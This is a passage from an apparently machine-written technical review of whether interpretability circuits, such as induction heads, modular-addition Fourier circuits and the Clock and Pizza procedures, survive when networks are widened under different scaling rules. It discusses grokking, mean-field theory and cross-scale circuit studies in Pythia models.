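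Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed, so the attention matrices in their earlier result probably converged partly because the heads were becoming more alike. If the heads in each layer became identical, the layer would have a single attention pattern. An induction circuit could still form, because its two steps are in different layers, but two heads in the same layer could no longer perform different functions.

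Adding heads of a fixed size avoids the collapse. Much like neurons, each head then behaves like an independent draw from a distribution that can contain many kinds. Using the older 1/√d scaling also kept the heads varied in experiments, although Bordelon and colleagues show that it has no stable infinite-size limit under ordinary gradient descent.

They also trained small language models on C4 with both kinds of attention scaling. Enlarging the heads helped much more under the scaling that kept the heads different from one another, yet the feature kernels of the residual stream were nearly identical under both. Two models can therefore have matching kernels even though their heads, which circuit researchers usually study, differ.

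Their exact theory covers ordinary gradient descent over a fixed number of steps, and they treat Adam only with rougher scaling arguments. Other theories simplify attention. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026), for example, models a layer as a distribution over heads but keeps one of each head's weight matrices fixed.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, come closer to studying an actual circuit by analyzing the copying step in the first layer of an induction circuit, where a head attends to the previous token. Their theory takes width to infinity with a scaling similar to μP and reduces the attention pattern to two numbers, which measure how strongly the head attends to all tokens equally and how strongly it attends to the previous token.

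With little training data, spreading attention evenly is the best solution. At about 300 training sequences in their example, the copying pattern becomes better, and the predicted solution jumps to it. Networks trained with Adam showed the same sudden drop in loss. Softmax is the standard function that turns scores into attention weights. When the researchers replaced it with a linear version, the copying pattern emerged gradually.

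This is good evidence that an infinite-width theory can describe how a circuit component forms. However, the task directly required copying, and the model had only one attention layer, so it lacked the second half of the induction circuit. The paper also doesn't compare the component across widths.

Evidence from ordinary language models is broader but less controlled. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They fed each model a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each head attended, from a token in the second copy, to the token that had followed it in the first. The number of updates before induction heads appeared was approximately

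574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the length of each in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Adding model size to the formula didn't significantly improve the prediction.

We would expect this result if the induction circuit forms in the same way at every large width, but the models also differed in depth and number of heads, and the comparison did not involve μP. The measurement detects only a head's behaviour, which different mechanisms could produce. A direct test would widen one μP transformer, with the data and depth unchanged, and compare the induction circuits part by part.

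### Does the function determine the neurons?

The May 2026 revision of *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (Xodarev, 2025) presents theorems to the effect that networks computing the same function must contain the same kinds of neuron, which would be very useful to know when studying circuits. The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with added noise and a penalty (of strength λ) that keeps the neurons spread out.

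The identifiability theorem states that two distributions of neurons that produce the same function must be the same, apart from dead neurons and changes that leave each neuron's contribution unaltered. For ReLU, one such change is doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight.

The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is two networks whose neurons all have the same input weights. In the first, every output weight is 1. In the second, half the output weights are 0.5 and half are 1.5. The average output weight is 1 in both, so the networks compute the same function, but their neurons make different contributions. The proof fails because equal functions guarantee only that the averages of the neurons' contributions are equal, and the argument also needs the averages of products of those contributions to be equal. The function determines at most the average output weight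 for each set of input weights.

According to the sparse-dictionary theorem, the neurons still active after long training fall into a limited number of exact types. The maximum number of types depends on how many components of the target exceed a threshold proportional to λ. If this were true, an interpreter could describe even an infinitely wide layer with a short list of detectors.

The paper's own remarks are evidence against this reading. Xodarev acknowledges that the penalty forces the neurons into a smooth spread of parameters, which rules out a finite set of exact types. Treating equivalent neurons as one doesn't restore a finite set, because it removes only one dimension of the spread with ReLU and none with many other activation functions. Xodarev then makes a weaker claim, that a small number of neurons could reproduce the same function. This tells us little about which neurons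 training produces, and it follows largely from the paper's starting assumption that a few neurons can approximate the target well.

Neurons in trained networks may still cluster into recognizable types, as the clover-leaf suggests, but these theorems don't prove it. Even correct versions would cover only networks with one hidden layer, where no hidden neuron uses another's output. The car detector in InceptionV1 and the induction circuit both depend on later components using the outputs of earlier ones.

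PIRAMID, the group behind the 2,048-neuron experiment, noted in its July 2026 plans that most theory describes kernels and predictions rather than the structure of hidden layers. It proposes training networks on known circuits, then trying to recover the gates and their connections with mean-field methods. The circuit that mean-field theorists have described most completely so far is a shallow one for modular addition.

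## Modular addition circuits in lazy, feature-learning, narrow and wide networks

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime number p and train a small network to give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. There are only p² possible pairs of a and b, so they can train the network on some pairs and test it on all the others. They have also worked out, almost neuron by neuron, how trained networks find the answer, so they can study what happens to a known circuit in a lazy or wider network.

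### How the Fourier circuit adds two numbers

Each number from 0 to p − 1 has its own input, which is 1 if the number is in the question and 0 otherwise, so the network starts with no information about the order of the numbers. A hidden neuron has one input weight for each number and one output weight for each possible answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. The weights started out random, but by the end of training each neuron's weights formed waves. Apart from their scale, they were

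input weight for the number j = cos(ωj + φ)

output weight for the answer j = cos(ωj + 2φ).

Here ω = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the neuron's frequency, the number of times its wave repeats over p numbers. The phase φ shifts the wave sideways. Researchers call this the Fourier circuit, after Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking patterns into waves.

Given the question a + b, the neuron adds the input weights for a and b. A standard identity turns the result into a product:

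cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The sum a + b now sits inside a single wave, but at half the original frequency. The nonlinear function corrects this. Squaring a cosine, for example, doubles its angle, which gives a wave in ω(a + b) + 2φ. This doubling is also why the output weights have twice the phase of the input weights. Multiplying by the output weight for a candidate answer c gives, up to a constant,

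cos²(ω(a − b)/2) × [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + terms that depend on φ].

The first term in the brackets is largest when c is the correct answer. The other terms are noise, and they cancel when the network adds up many neurons with evenly spread phases.

This calculation uses squaring because it is simpler than ReLU. The substitution is reasonable because the trained network's accuracy stayed at 100% when He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. Replacing ReLU with cubing cut accuracy to 3.6%, because the circuit relies on the part of the activation function that treats x and −x alike.

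For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. The table shows cos(ω(5 + 4 − c)) for each candidate answer c at the three possible frequencies ω.

| Candidate answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
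| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives some wrong answers a fairly high score, but only the correct answer scores well at all three. The network needs no separate step for wrapping around, since adding 7 to the sum shifts each wave by a whole number of cycles.

The table leaves out the factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2), which weakens some frequencies more than others. With this factor included, the correct answer scores 1.25, the answers 1 and 3 (4 + 4 and 5 + 5 modulo 7) score about 0.38 each, and the rest score −0.5. He and colleagues prove that, when the neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly, these false peaks appear at double each input but score lower than the correct answer.

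Width affects how well the neurons cover the frequencies. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all the frequencies, and the one with the best combination of initial size and phase outgrows the others. In the network with 512 neurons, each of the 11 frequencies had its own neurons. A network can solve the task with far fewer neurons, but it may then use fewer frequencies or cancel the noise less cleanly.

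### Why a lazy network needs so much of the addition table

A fully lazy network can't build this circuit because its neurons keep their random mixtures of frequencies, but it can still memorize the training answers. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer that squares its activations, on two versions of the task. In the classification version, the network predicts the answer to a + b. In the regression version, it receives a, b and c and predicts whether a + b gives c. For regression, the paper proves that the network's neural tangent kernel can fit n training examples perfectly at a width of about n/p, ignoring constants and logarithms.

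Good performance on unseen examples takes far more data in the kernel regime than it does with feature learning.

| Version | Possible examples | Needed by a kernel method | Enough with feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | A fixed fraction of p³ | About p² |
| Classification | p² | A fixed fraction of p² | About p^(5/3) |

The last column also omits constants and logarithms. For p near 1,000, it suggests that roughly a tenth of the million possible questions is enough for classification. That share shrinks as p grows, while the share a kernel method needs does not. With less data than it needs, the kernel method has an average squared error at least half that of a system that always outputs zero.

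The kernel bound comes from a symmetry. Before training, the network treats all numbers alike, so swapping the labels 5 and 12 throughout the data wouldn't change how hard the task is. Neither would any other relabelling of the first inputs, the second inputs or the answers. Most of the resulting tables have no apparent pattern, but a kernel method with this symmetry must do as well on them, on average, as on real addition.

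A kernel method trained on n examples can only combine n fixed functions. The relabelled tables vary in so many ways that these functions capture, on average, only about n/p³ of the variation in one table. Capturing half of that variation therefore takes about half of all possible examples.

Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient descent on the full network has the same symmetry. But the limit does not apply to the full network, because training reshapes its functions in response to the answers.

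The lower bound concerns squared error, so it doesn't rule out a kernel method that often ranks the correct answer first despite a large error. The feature-learning bounds require a regression network to fit the training data while keeping its largest weight small, and a classification network to separate the correct answer from the others by a wide margin relative to its largest weight. In the regression experiments, gradient descent with a slight penalty on the largest weight found networks that generalized.

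These results give a clear case of a circuit that doesn't survive widening. A narrow network may learn the Fourier circuit from a modest share of the addition table. But a network widened towards the kernel limit and trained for a fixed number of steps doesn't form the circuit's waves.

### Grokking as a late escape from the lazy regime

Networks trained on modular addition often memorize the training questions long before they can answer new ones. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that the network first fits the training data lazily and only later learns features that generalize.

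On this account, grokking requires three things:

- The initial kernel suits the task poorly, so a lazy solution generalizes badly.
- The training set is large enough for feature learning to succeed, but small enough for the network to fit it without generalizing.
- The network starts out lazy enough to fit the training data before its features have changed much.

They worked out the theory on a simpler problem, in which the target is the square of one direction in a D-dimensional input. A kernel method needs about D² examples, while a network that learns features needs only about D. When a network trained on an intermediate number of examples, its test loss first rose, because it was fitting the data partly with a linear function unrelated to the target. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its neurons began to line up with the relevant direction and the test loss fell.

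The best evidence for the proposal comes from experiments that change only how lazy the network is. Kumar and colleagues did this with the output multiplier α. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering α enough removed it. The same happened in a two-layer network on modular arithmetic, a one-layer transformer on modular addition and an image classifier on handwritten digits. The transformer used Adam with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), although the theory covers only plain gradient descent.

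On the squared-direction problem, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as quadrupling α. Mohamadi and colleagues found that smaller initial weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy on modular addition, but slowed training. They also found that in networks that grokked, the neural tangent kernel changed far more after the network had fitted the training data than before.

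Kumar and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. This is a counterexample to earlier explanations, which attributed grokking to a late fall in the overall size of the weights, usually caused by weight decay. Weight decay may still matter when it is used. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that the causal role of weight size remains unclear.

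The memorizing phase is also less lazy than the simplest version of this account suggests. He and colleagues trained their network on 75% of the questions with strong weight decay. While it was memorizing, the frequencies inside each neuron were already growing at different rates, and those that would eventually dominate had begun to outgrow the rest. Weight decay then removed the other frequencies as the test loss fell. Poor test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network's features have not changed.

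### Same features, different encodings

Since a smaller initial scale can remove the delay, researchers can compare a network that grokked with one that learned steadily. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) did this for addition modulo 113 in *Grokking vs. Learning*. They kept the architecture the same, used 70% of the questions, and varied only a multiplier on the initial weights. Networks with a multiplier above about 0.4 grokked.

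Both kinds of network learned the Fourier circuit. A measure of how strongly each neuron concentrates on one frequency averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. A neuron that responds to the sine and cosine of a single frequency typically scores 0.5. In the grokked networks, this concentration kept increasing during the long plateau in test accuracy, which agrees with He and colleagues.

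The networks differed in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Among the steadily trained networks, those with a smaller initial scale could lose more weights but had slightly higher training loss. Among the grokked networks, the initial scale made no clear difference. A researcher looking for circuits by deleting weights could therefore find a large circuit in one network and a small one in another, even though both use the same waves.

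This difference in encoding disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, and it did not appear in a second task, classifying simulated magnets. With weight decay ten times as strong, the experimenters could delete 95% of the weights in one setting with a 5% drop in accuracy, but the neurons' concentration on single frequencies had also fallen almost tenfold. That network was losing the Fourier circuit, so it is a poor example of the same features in a compact form.

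### A sharp transition in a wide Bayesian network

These experiments follow networks during training. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) instead study a wide network after it has trained with random noise until the distribution of its weights stops changing. This is the Bayesian form of training mentioned in the discussion of mean-field theory. They predict that Fourier features appear suddenly when the noise falls below a threshold.

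In their theory, the neurons are independent and so are the frequencies within each neuron. Let s be the strength of one frequency in a neuron's input weights. Up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of its probability is

p × [s − u × a² × s² + γs³/3].

The most probable strengths are those that make this expression smallest. The first term is the cost of having larger weights. The second is the benefit of reducing the network's error a, which is 1 before it has learned anything. The third, with a small constant γ, is an extra penalty that keeps the weights finite. The constant u combines the settings:

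u = 2σₐ²p² / (nσ⁴),

where n is the width, σ² is the amount of noise, and σₐ²/n is the variance of the output weights in the absence of data.

When u is small, the expression is smallest at s = 0, so the neurons have no preferred frequency. As u rises, a second minimum forms at large s and drops until it equals the first. Because p multiplies the whole expression, a tiny difference between the two minima makes one far more probable than the other. The network therefore jumps to strong Fourier features without passing through moderate ones.

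The jump affects some neurons before others. As some neurons pick up a frequency, the error a falls, which reduces the benefit for the rest and keeps the two low points at the same height. The same thing happens when vapour condenses, with droplets and vapour coexisting for a while. In an example with p = 401 and n = 1,000, neurons with and without a frequency coexist as the noise σ² falls from about 0.227 to about 0.175, and the error drops by about 30% over that range.

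Because u is inversely proportional to width, widening the network fourfold with the other settings fixed cuts u to a quarter, which can push the network back to the side without Fourier features. Dividing both σₐ² and σ² by four restores u. The variance of the output weights is then 16 times smaller than before the widening, as it would be under μP. Whether the circuit survives widening therefore again depends on the scaling rule.

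These figures for modular addition are predictions, obtained by solving the theory's equations numerically. Rubin and colleagues tested the approach with trained networks on a different task with a cubic target, where the transition became sharper as they scaled up the networks. For modular addition, the theory assumes that the training set contains every question, so it cannot describe the gap between training and test accuracy. It predicts that features change suddenly as the noise, the width or another setting varies, which is different from predicting a sudden change during training. The gradual sharpening of frequencies during the plateau suggests that the features change less abruptly over training than test accuracy does.

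### Clock and Pizza networks at different widths

Networks that learn Fourier features may still differ in the rest of their circuits. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two procedures for computing the sum. Both represent each number as an angle on a circle.

The Clock procedure, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier in 2023, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying parts of one number's vector by parts of the other's, and attention can do that. The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and finds which pair of opposite slices it falls in. This requires only addition and something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can supply. The logits for answer c at one frequency are

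Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is small when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer scores 1 at each of the three frequencies under the Clock formula, but 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 under the Pizza formula. Pizza networks compensate by combining several circles. An example network scored 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

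To see what determines which procedure a network learns, Zhong and colleagues sampled widths between 32 and 512 and "attention rates" between 0, where the attention pattern is constant, and 1, where it is fully learned. High attention rates gave Clock networks and low ones gave Pizza networks, with a sharp boundary between them. The boundary lay at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so widening a network at a fixed rate could switch it from Clock to Pizza. They attribute this to wider networks having more capable linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number.

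Every network trained for 20,000 passes over 80% of the questions, using Adam with weight decay and a learning rate of 0.001 at all widths. The paper states no rule for scaling these settings with width. Under μP, the learning rate for hidden weights would have been 16 times lower at width 512 than at width 32. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of width from that of how far each layer's features moved.

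Laziness probably does not explain the switch. The networks in the main comparison all reached 100% accuracy on unseen questions and had circular embeddings, so they had learned features at every width. Because the learning rate was fixed, each step could also move a hidden neuron further in a wide network than in a narrow one, whereas neurons move less as a network becomes lazy.

The size of each attention head also changed with width, growing from 8 dimensions to 128 because the number of heads stayed at four. In one network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and later faded. If networks of different widths pass through this stage at different speeds, their classification could depend partly on when training stopped. Repeating the experiment under μP with different training times would help separate these possibilities.

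### One geometry behind both procedures

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They group the first-layer neurons by frequency and study the shape that each group's activations form over all the questions.

Before the nonlinearity, the response of a typical neuron is

cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂),

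with one phase for each input. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group's activations lie on a flat disc, whose points are the sums of two points on a circle. This is the shape that the Pizza procedure uses. If the phases are unrelated, the activations lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions to describe here. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, produced by adding its coordinates in pairs.

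Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs a and b activated each neuron most strongly. In networks with constant attention and those with learned attention, these peaks mostly fell where a and b were close together, as equal phases would imply. The distance between the two designs' distributions of peaks was 0.034, compared with 0.289 between two simpler designs known to produce a disc and a torus.

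This is good evidence that the first layers share a geometry, but the two kinds of network are not identical. The distance between them was 0.775 on Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether the logits respond in the same way to both inputs, but that measure did not separate every pair of networks. A few neurons in the networks with learned attention also responded directly to the sum of the inputs, as the Clock procedure would require.

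The two example networks also failed differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of embeddings. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. It is reasonable to describe their first-layer geometry as one algorithm, but that description would not have predicted this result.

Whether widening changes the circuit therefore depends on what a researcher compares. Individual neurons in Clock and Pizza networks have the same kind of waves, and groups of neurons form the same disc, but the logits can depend on the inputs in different ways. The boundary that Zhong and colleagues found may mark a change in how strongly a network uses attention to combine its inputs, with the Fourier features intact on both sides. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not vary the width, so their results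 cannot show whether the shared disc persists across that boundary as a network gets wider.

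## Tests of whether findings from narrow networks hold in wide ones

Most of the modular-addition experiments kept the width fixed or changed it without a stated scaling rule. Ma and colleagues varied the width under two known scaling rules, although they didn't look for circuits. They trained a neural network to predict a property of narrow networks from their weights, then tested it on much wider ones. Its predictions should have stayed accurate if the patterns it learned from narrow networks' weights also held in wide ones.

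### Reading the weights of other networks

The reading network treats another network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. Each node repeatedly collects messages from its neighbours, and the prediction combines the final states of all the nodes. The same rules apply to every node in a layer, so the method works on networks of any width.

Ma and colleagues set two tasks, with two datasets for each.

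| Task | Narrow networks used for training | Training width | Largest test width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit stored in a network | 51,000, from MNIST | 24 | 1,024 (42.7 times) |
| Name the garment stored in a network | 56,000, from Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 1,024 (32 times) |
| Predict a classifier's accuracy | 8,000, trained on CIFAR-10 | 16 channels | 512 channels (32 times) |
| Predict a classifier's accuracy | 8,000, trained on house numbers | 16 channels | 512 channels (32 times) |

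In the first two rows, each network stores a single picture. Given the coordinates of a point, it outputs the brightness there. The reading network has to name the pictured object from the weights alone. In the other two rows, it has to predict how well a small image classifier will do on new images.

The wide test networks started from their own random weights. Ma and colleagues trained one set under standard parameterization (SP) and another under maximal-update parameterization (μP), with the training width as the base width. The reading network therefore learned from the same kind of narrow network in both cases, so any difference between SP and μP at larger widths comes from how the wide networks trained.

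### Duplicated neurons

The simplest way to widen a network without changing its function is to duplicate its neurons. Suppose a hidden neuron has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2 to the next layer. Two copies of the neuron, each with an outgoing weight of 0.2, contribute 0.6 each, so the total is still 1.2.

An ordinary reading network gives different answers for the two versions because it adds up messages from twice as many neurons and the weights it reads are half as large. Ma and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, averaging the messages instead of adding them, and averaging over the neurons in each layer before the final prediction. Leaving out any one of these steps made the predictions change when neurons were duplicated.

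The copies' outgoing weights don't have to be equal. Weights of 0.4 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.1, also give a total of 1.2. The wide network still computes the same function and its neurons have the same activations, but its individual weights are quite different. Someone who traced a circuit by following the largest weights could draw a different diagram for each version.

Inspecting weights one at a time can mislead in another way. Suppose a hidden layer of width n has a weight matrix with perpendicular rows, and every weight is 1/n or −1/n. The matrix shrinks every vector by a factor of √n, or 32 at a width of 1,024, so the layer contributes almost nothing. But after multiplication by n, every weight has size 1 at any width. A reading network that uses the sizes of individual weights would treat this layer as far from zero.

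Ma and colleagues' solution was a "matrix-product" version of the reading network, which uses a weight matrix only by multiplying it with lists of neuron features, so matrices that act on vectors in nearly the same way lead to nearly the same prediction. They observed no loss of accuracy at the training width, though the restriction could have caused one.

### Results at widths outside the training data

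The results on networks widened by hand matched the design. When the copies shared their weights equally, both modified versions kept exactly the same accuracy. When the weights were split unevenly, only a matrix-product version that passes messages only from input to output kept exactly the same accuracy.

Wide networks trained from scratch are a harder test because they may not resemble duplicated narrow ones. On all four datasets, accuracy at larger widths was lowest for the original reading network, higher for the version with the changes for duplication, and highest for the matrix-product version. All three did much better on μP networks than on SP ones. Only the matrix-product version reading μP networks scored nearly the same at every width.

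For CIFAR-10 classifiers with 512 channels under μP, one of the original reading networks ranked the classifiers well but predicted their accuracies on the wrong scale. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.761, but R² was −1.450. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for guessing the average accuracy every time. The changes for duplication raised R² to 0.714 and left the rank correlation almost the same, at 0.756. On SP classifiers, reading networks of a simpler design also got the ranking wrong, with or without those changes.

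Some of the decline under SP may come from the test networks, because wide SP networks stored their pictures less accurately even though Ma and colleagues retuned the learning rate at every width. For the digits, the best learning rate fell 20-fold as width grew 42.7-fold. A 1/√n rule would have cut it 6.5-fold, and a 1/n rule 42.7-fold. Ma and colleagues argue that the loss of picture quality is too small to explain the whole decline.

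The comparison on the accuracy task is less fair to SP because the classifiers' learning rates came from the same range at every width, so wide SP networks did not get the lower rates they usually need. The SP networks' typical accuracy also drifted with width, which made it harder to predict. The picture-storing networks therefore give the fairer comparison, and μP led there too.

### Why SP weights drift apart

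Ma and colleagues prove that the weights of trained μP networks with one hidden layer and different widths become close to each other. The proof groups the weights by hidden neuron and multiplies each output weight by the width n to put all widths on the same scale. Under μP, these groups behave like independent draws from one distribution, as in mean-field theory, so a wider network is a larger sample from the same distribution. As the training width grows, the reading network's error at that width therefore approaches its error at every larger width.

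Under SP, the output weights start at about 1/√n, so multiplying them by n gives about √n, which is 4.9 at a width of 24 and 32 at a width of 1,024. Under μP with a base width of 24, the product stays at 4.9 at every width. The rescaled weights of SP networks start further apart the more the networks differ in width, and they don't approach a common distribution as width grows.

The argument does not extend to deeper networks, even under μP. Duplicating every neuron in a network of width 1,000 produces a 2,000 × 2,000 hidden matrix with a rank of at most 1,000, so it sends at least half of all directions to zero. A randomly initialized matrix of that size stretches well over half of its directions by a noticeable amount. No reordering of neurons can remove this difference, so the two networks' weights are not close at initialization. Whether training brings them closer is unknown.

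Ma and colleagues avoid this problem with a second theorem, which covers any fixed depth but concerns predictions instead of weights. The matrix-product network only multiplies weight matrices by vectors and applies simple functions to the results. Existing theory gives the infinite-width limit of such calculations under μP, so the reading network's prediction must also converge. The theorem assumes that the reading network can represent the correct answer exactly or almost exactly. Both theorems cover fully connected networks trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width.

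For circuits, the contrast between the two theorems is more useful than either guarantee. A method can give consistent results across widths even when the weights don't match, provided that it depends on averages over many neurons, which a list of particular neurons and connections does not.

The reading network may also have succeeded without learning anything about mechanisms. The pictured object and the accuracy are both properties of the function a network computes, and under the first theorem the reading network can predict only such properties. The matrix-product version passes vectors through the weights layer by layer, much as the original network processes an input, so it could learn what a network outputs without identifying which neurons do what.

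Ma and colleagues tested small image classifiers and networks with two hidden layers, but no transformers. One could test circuits more directly by training a reading network to tell narrow Clock networks from narrow Pizza networks, then trying it on wider ones.

### One circuit across the Pythia models

Most evidence about actual circuits comes from language models, where researchers have had less control over width. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They treated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) as the possible parts of a circuit. For each of four simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's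 performance when all other connections carried signals from an altered input.

They examined one circuit in detail. It completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the answer is Anna. In Pythia it has these main steps, most of them familiar from earlier work on GPT-2:

- Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that Tom has appeared twice.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from Tom.
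- Name-mover heads attend to Anna and copy the name to the output.
- Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name, which helps the model answer correctly. In GPT-2, these heads had lowered the score of the correct name and hurt performance.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model used these steps by disrupting the expected heads and comparing the effect with that of disrupting every head that could have influenced the same step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70%. The smallest of these models did the task without duplicate-token heads, but the other steps were present at every size.

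This is good evidence that one algorithm recurs across model sizes, but parts of the mechanism could still differ. If the expected heads account for 60% of a step, other heads account for the remaining 40%, and what those heads do could change with model size without lowering the score.

The heads that carried out each step changed even within one training run. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in the fifth layer began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held up. A researcher who compared models by head position could conclude that the circuit had vanished, even though the model still used the same algorithm.

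Attention heads also formed at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens in most models, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. But larger models did not always learn faster. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the name task about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit was 0.9 for a year-completion task, 0.72 for both the name task and matching verbs to subjects, and 0.6 for choosing pronouns. With only six Pythia models in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and only the result for years clearly does.

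Tigges and colleagues warn that they chose tasks small models could do. Harder tasks allow more possible algorithms, and a larger model might use one that a smaller model cannot. They also studied only one family of models, with one training run at each size.

### How well model suites isolate width

The models in Biderman and colleagues' Pythia suite differ in depth, learning rate and number of attention heads as well as width. Two of them can therefore have different circuits because one has more layers to compute in steps, even if width has no effect.

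Two pairs of models in the suite come closer to testing width, because the models in each pair have the same number of layers and heads per layer.

| Pair | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 0.0003 and 0.0002 |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | 0.00016 and 0.00012 |

In both pairs the learning rate falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the width, although the exponent for the whole suite is less clear. Tigges and colleagues found the name circuit in both models of the first pair, but did not search for circuits in the 6.9B model because of the compute required. The suite's best evidence on width alone is one circuit that survived a doubling of width, whereas Ma and colleagues tested networks up to 42.7 times as wide as the ones they trained on.

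Differences in head size also complicate comparisons of circuits across widths. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found induction circuits of only 3 to 11 heads in five models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to models with about a billion. The circuit had 11 heads in Pythia 410M but 3 in Pythia 1B, which is twice as wide. However, each head has 64 dimensions in the smaller model and 256 in the larger one, so the two circuits are almost the same size when measured in total dimensions (704 and 768).

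The count also depends on the definition of a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* identified 25 heads in Pythia 1.4B with the attention pattern of an induction head, all in the part of the circuit that appeared under every input condition. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, such heads were more common in this shared part than elsewhere. The copying mechanism therefore seems to be the stable core of these circuits, even though the rest varies more in larger models.

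### The same task in other models

Evidence from other model families is less encouraging. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with about a billion parameters on the same name task. The heads that mattered differed between models, as did the kind of attention pattern that carried the relevant information. The paper also cites a study of Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model, which used different heads for a task familiar from small models.

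It would not be a problem if the models only used different heads, since heads exchange roles during a single Pythia run. A different kind of attention pattern is more serious because it suggests that information reaches the output by another route. These models are similar in size, so the difference probably comes from their data or architecture. The agreement within Pythia may depend on every model having seen the same data in the same order.

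A fair comparison across widths also requires knowing how much two networks of the same width differ when only their random seeds do. Some properties are stable across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same point in training in every run of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. With only one run per size, Tigges and colleagues could not tell whether their 160-million-parameter model lacked duplicate-token heads because of its size or its seed.

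Even a single network can support conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and individual circuits had several valid interpretations. When they instead started with two candidate algorithms and tested for each by intervening on the neurons, both passed perfectly.

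A researcher who finds matching circuits in a narrow and a wide network may have picked the matching pair from many candidates. A mismatch is equally ambiguous, because the search may have returned different circuits from the same set of candidates. Using the same search procedure on both networks, with settings fixed in advance, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Why features need alignment before comparison

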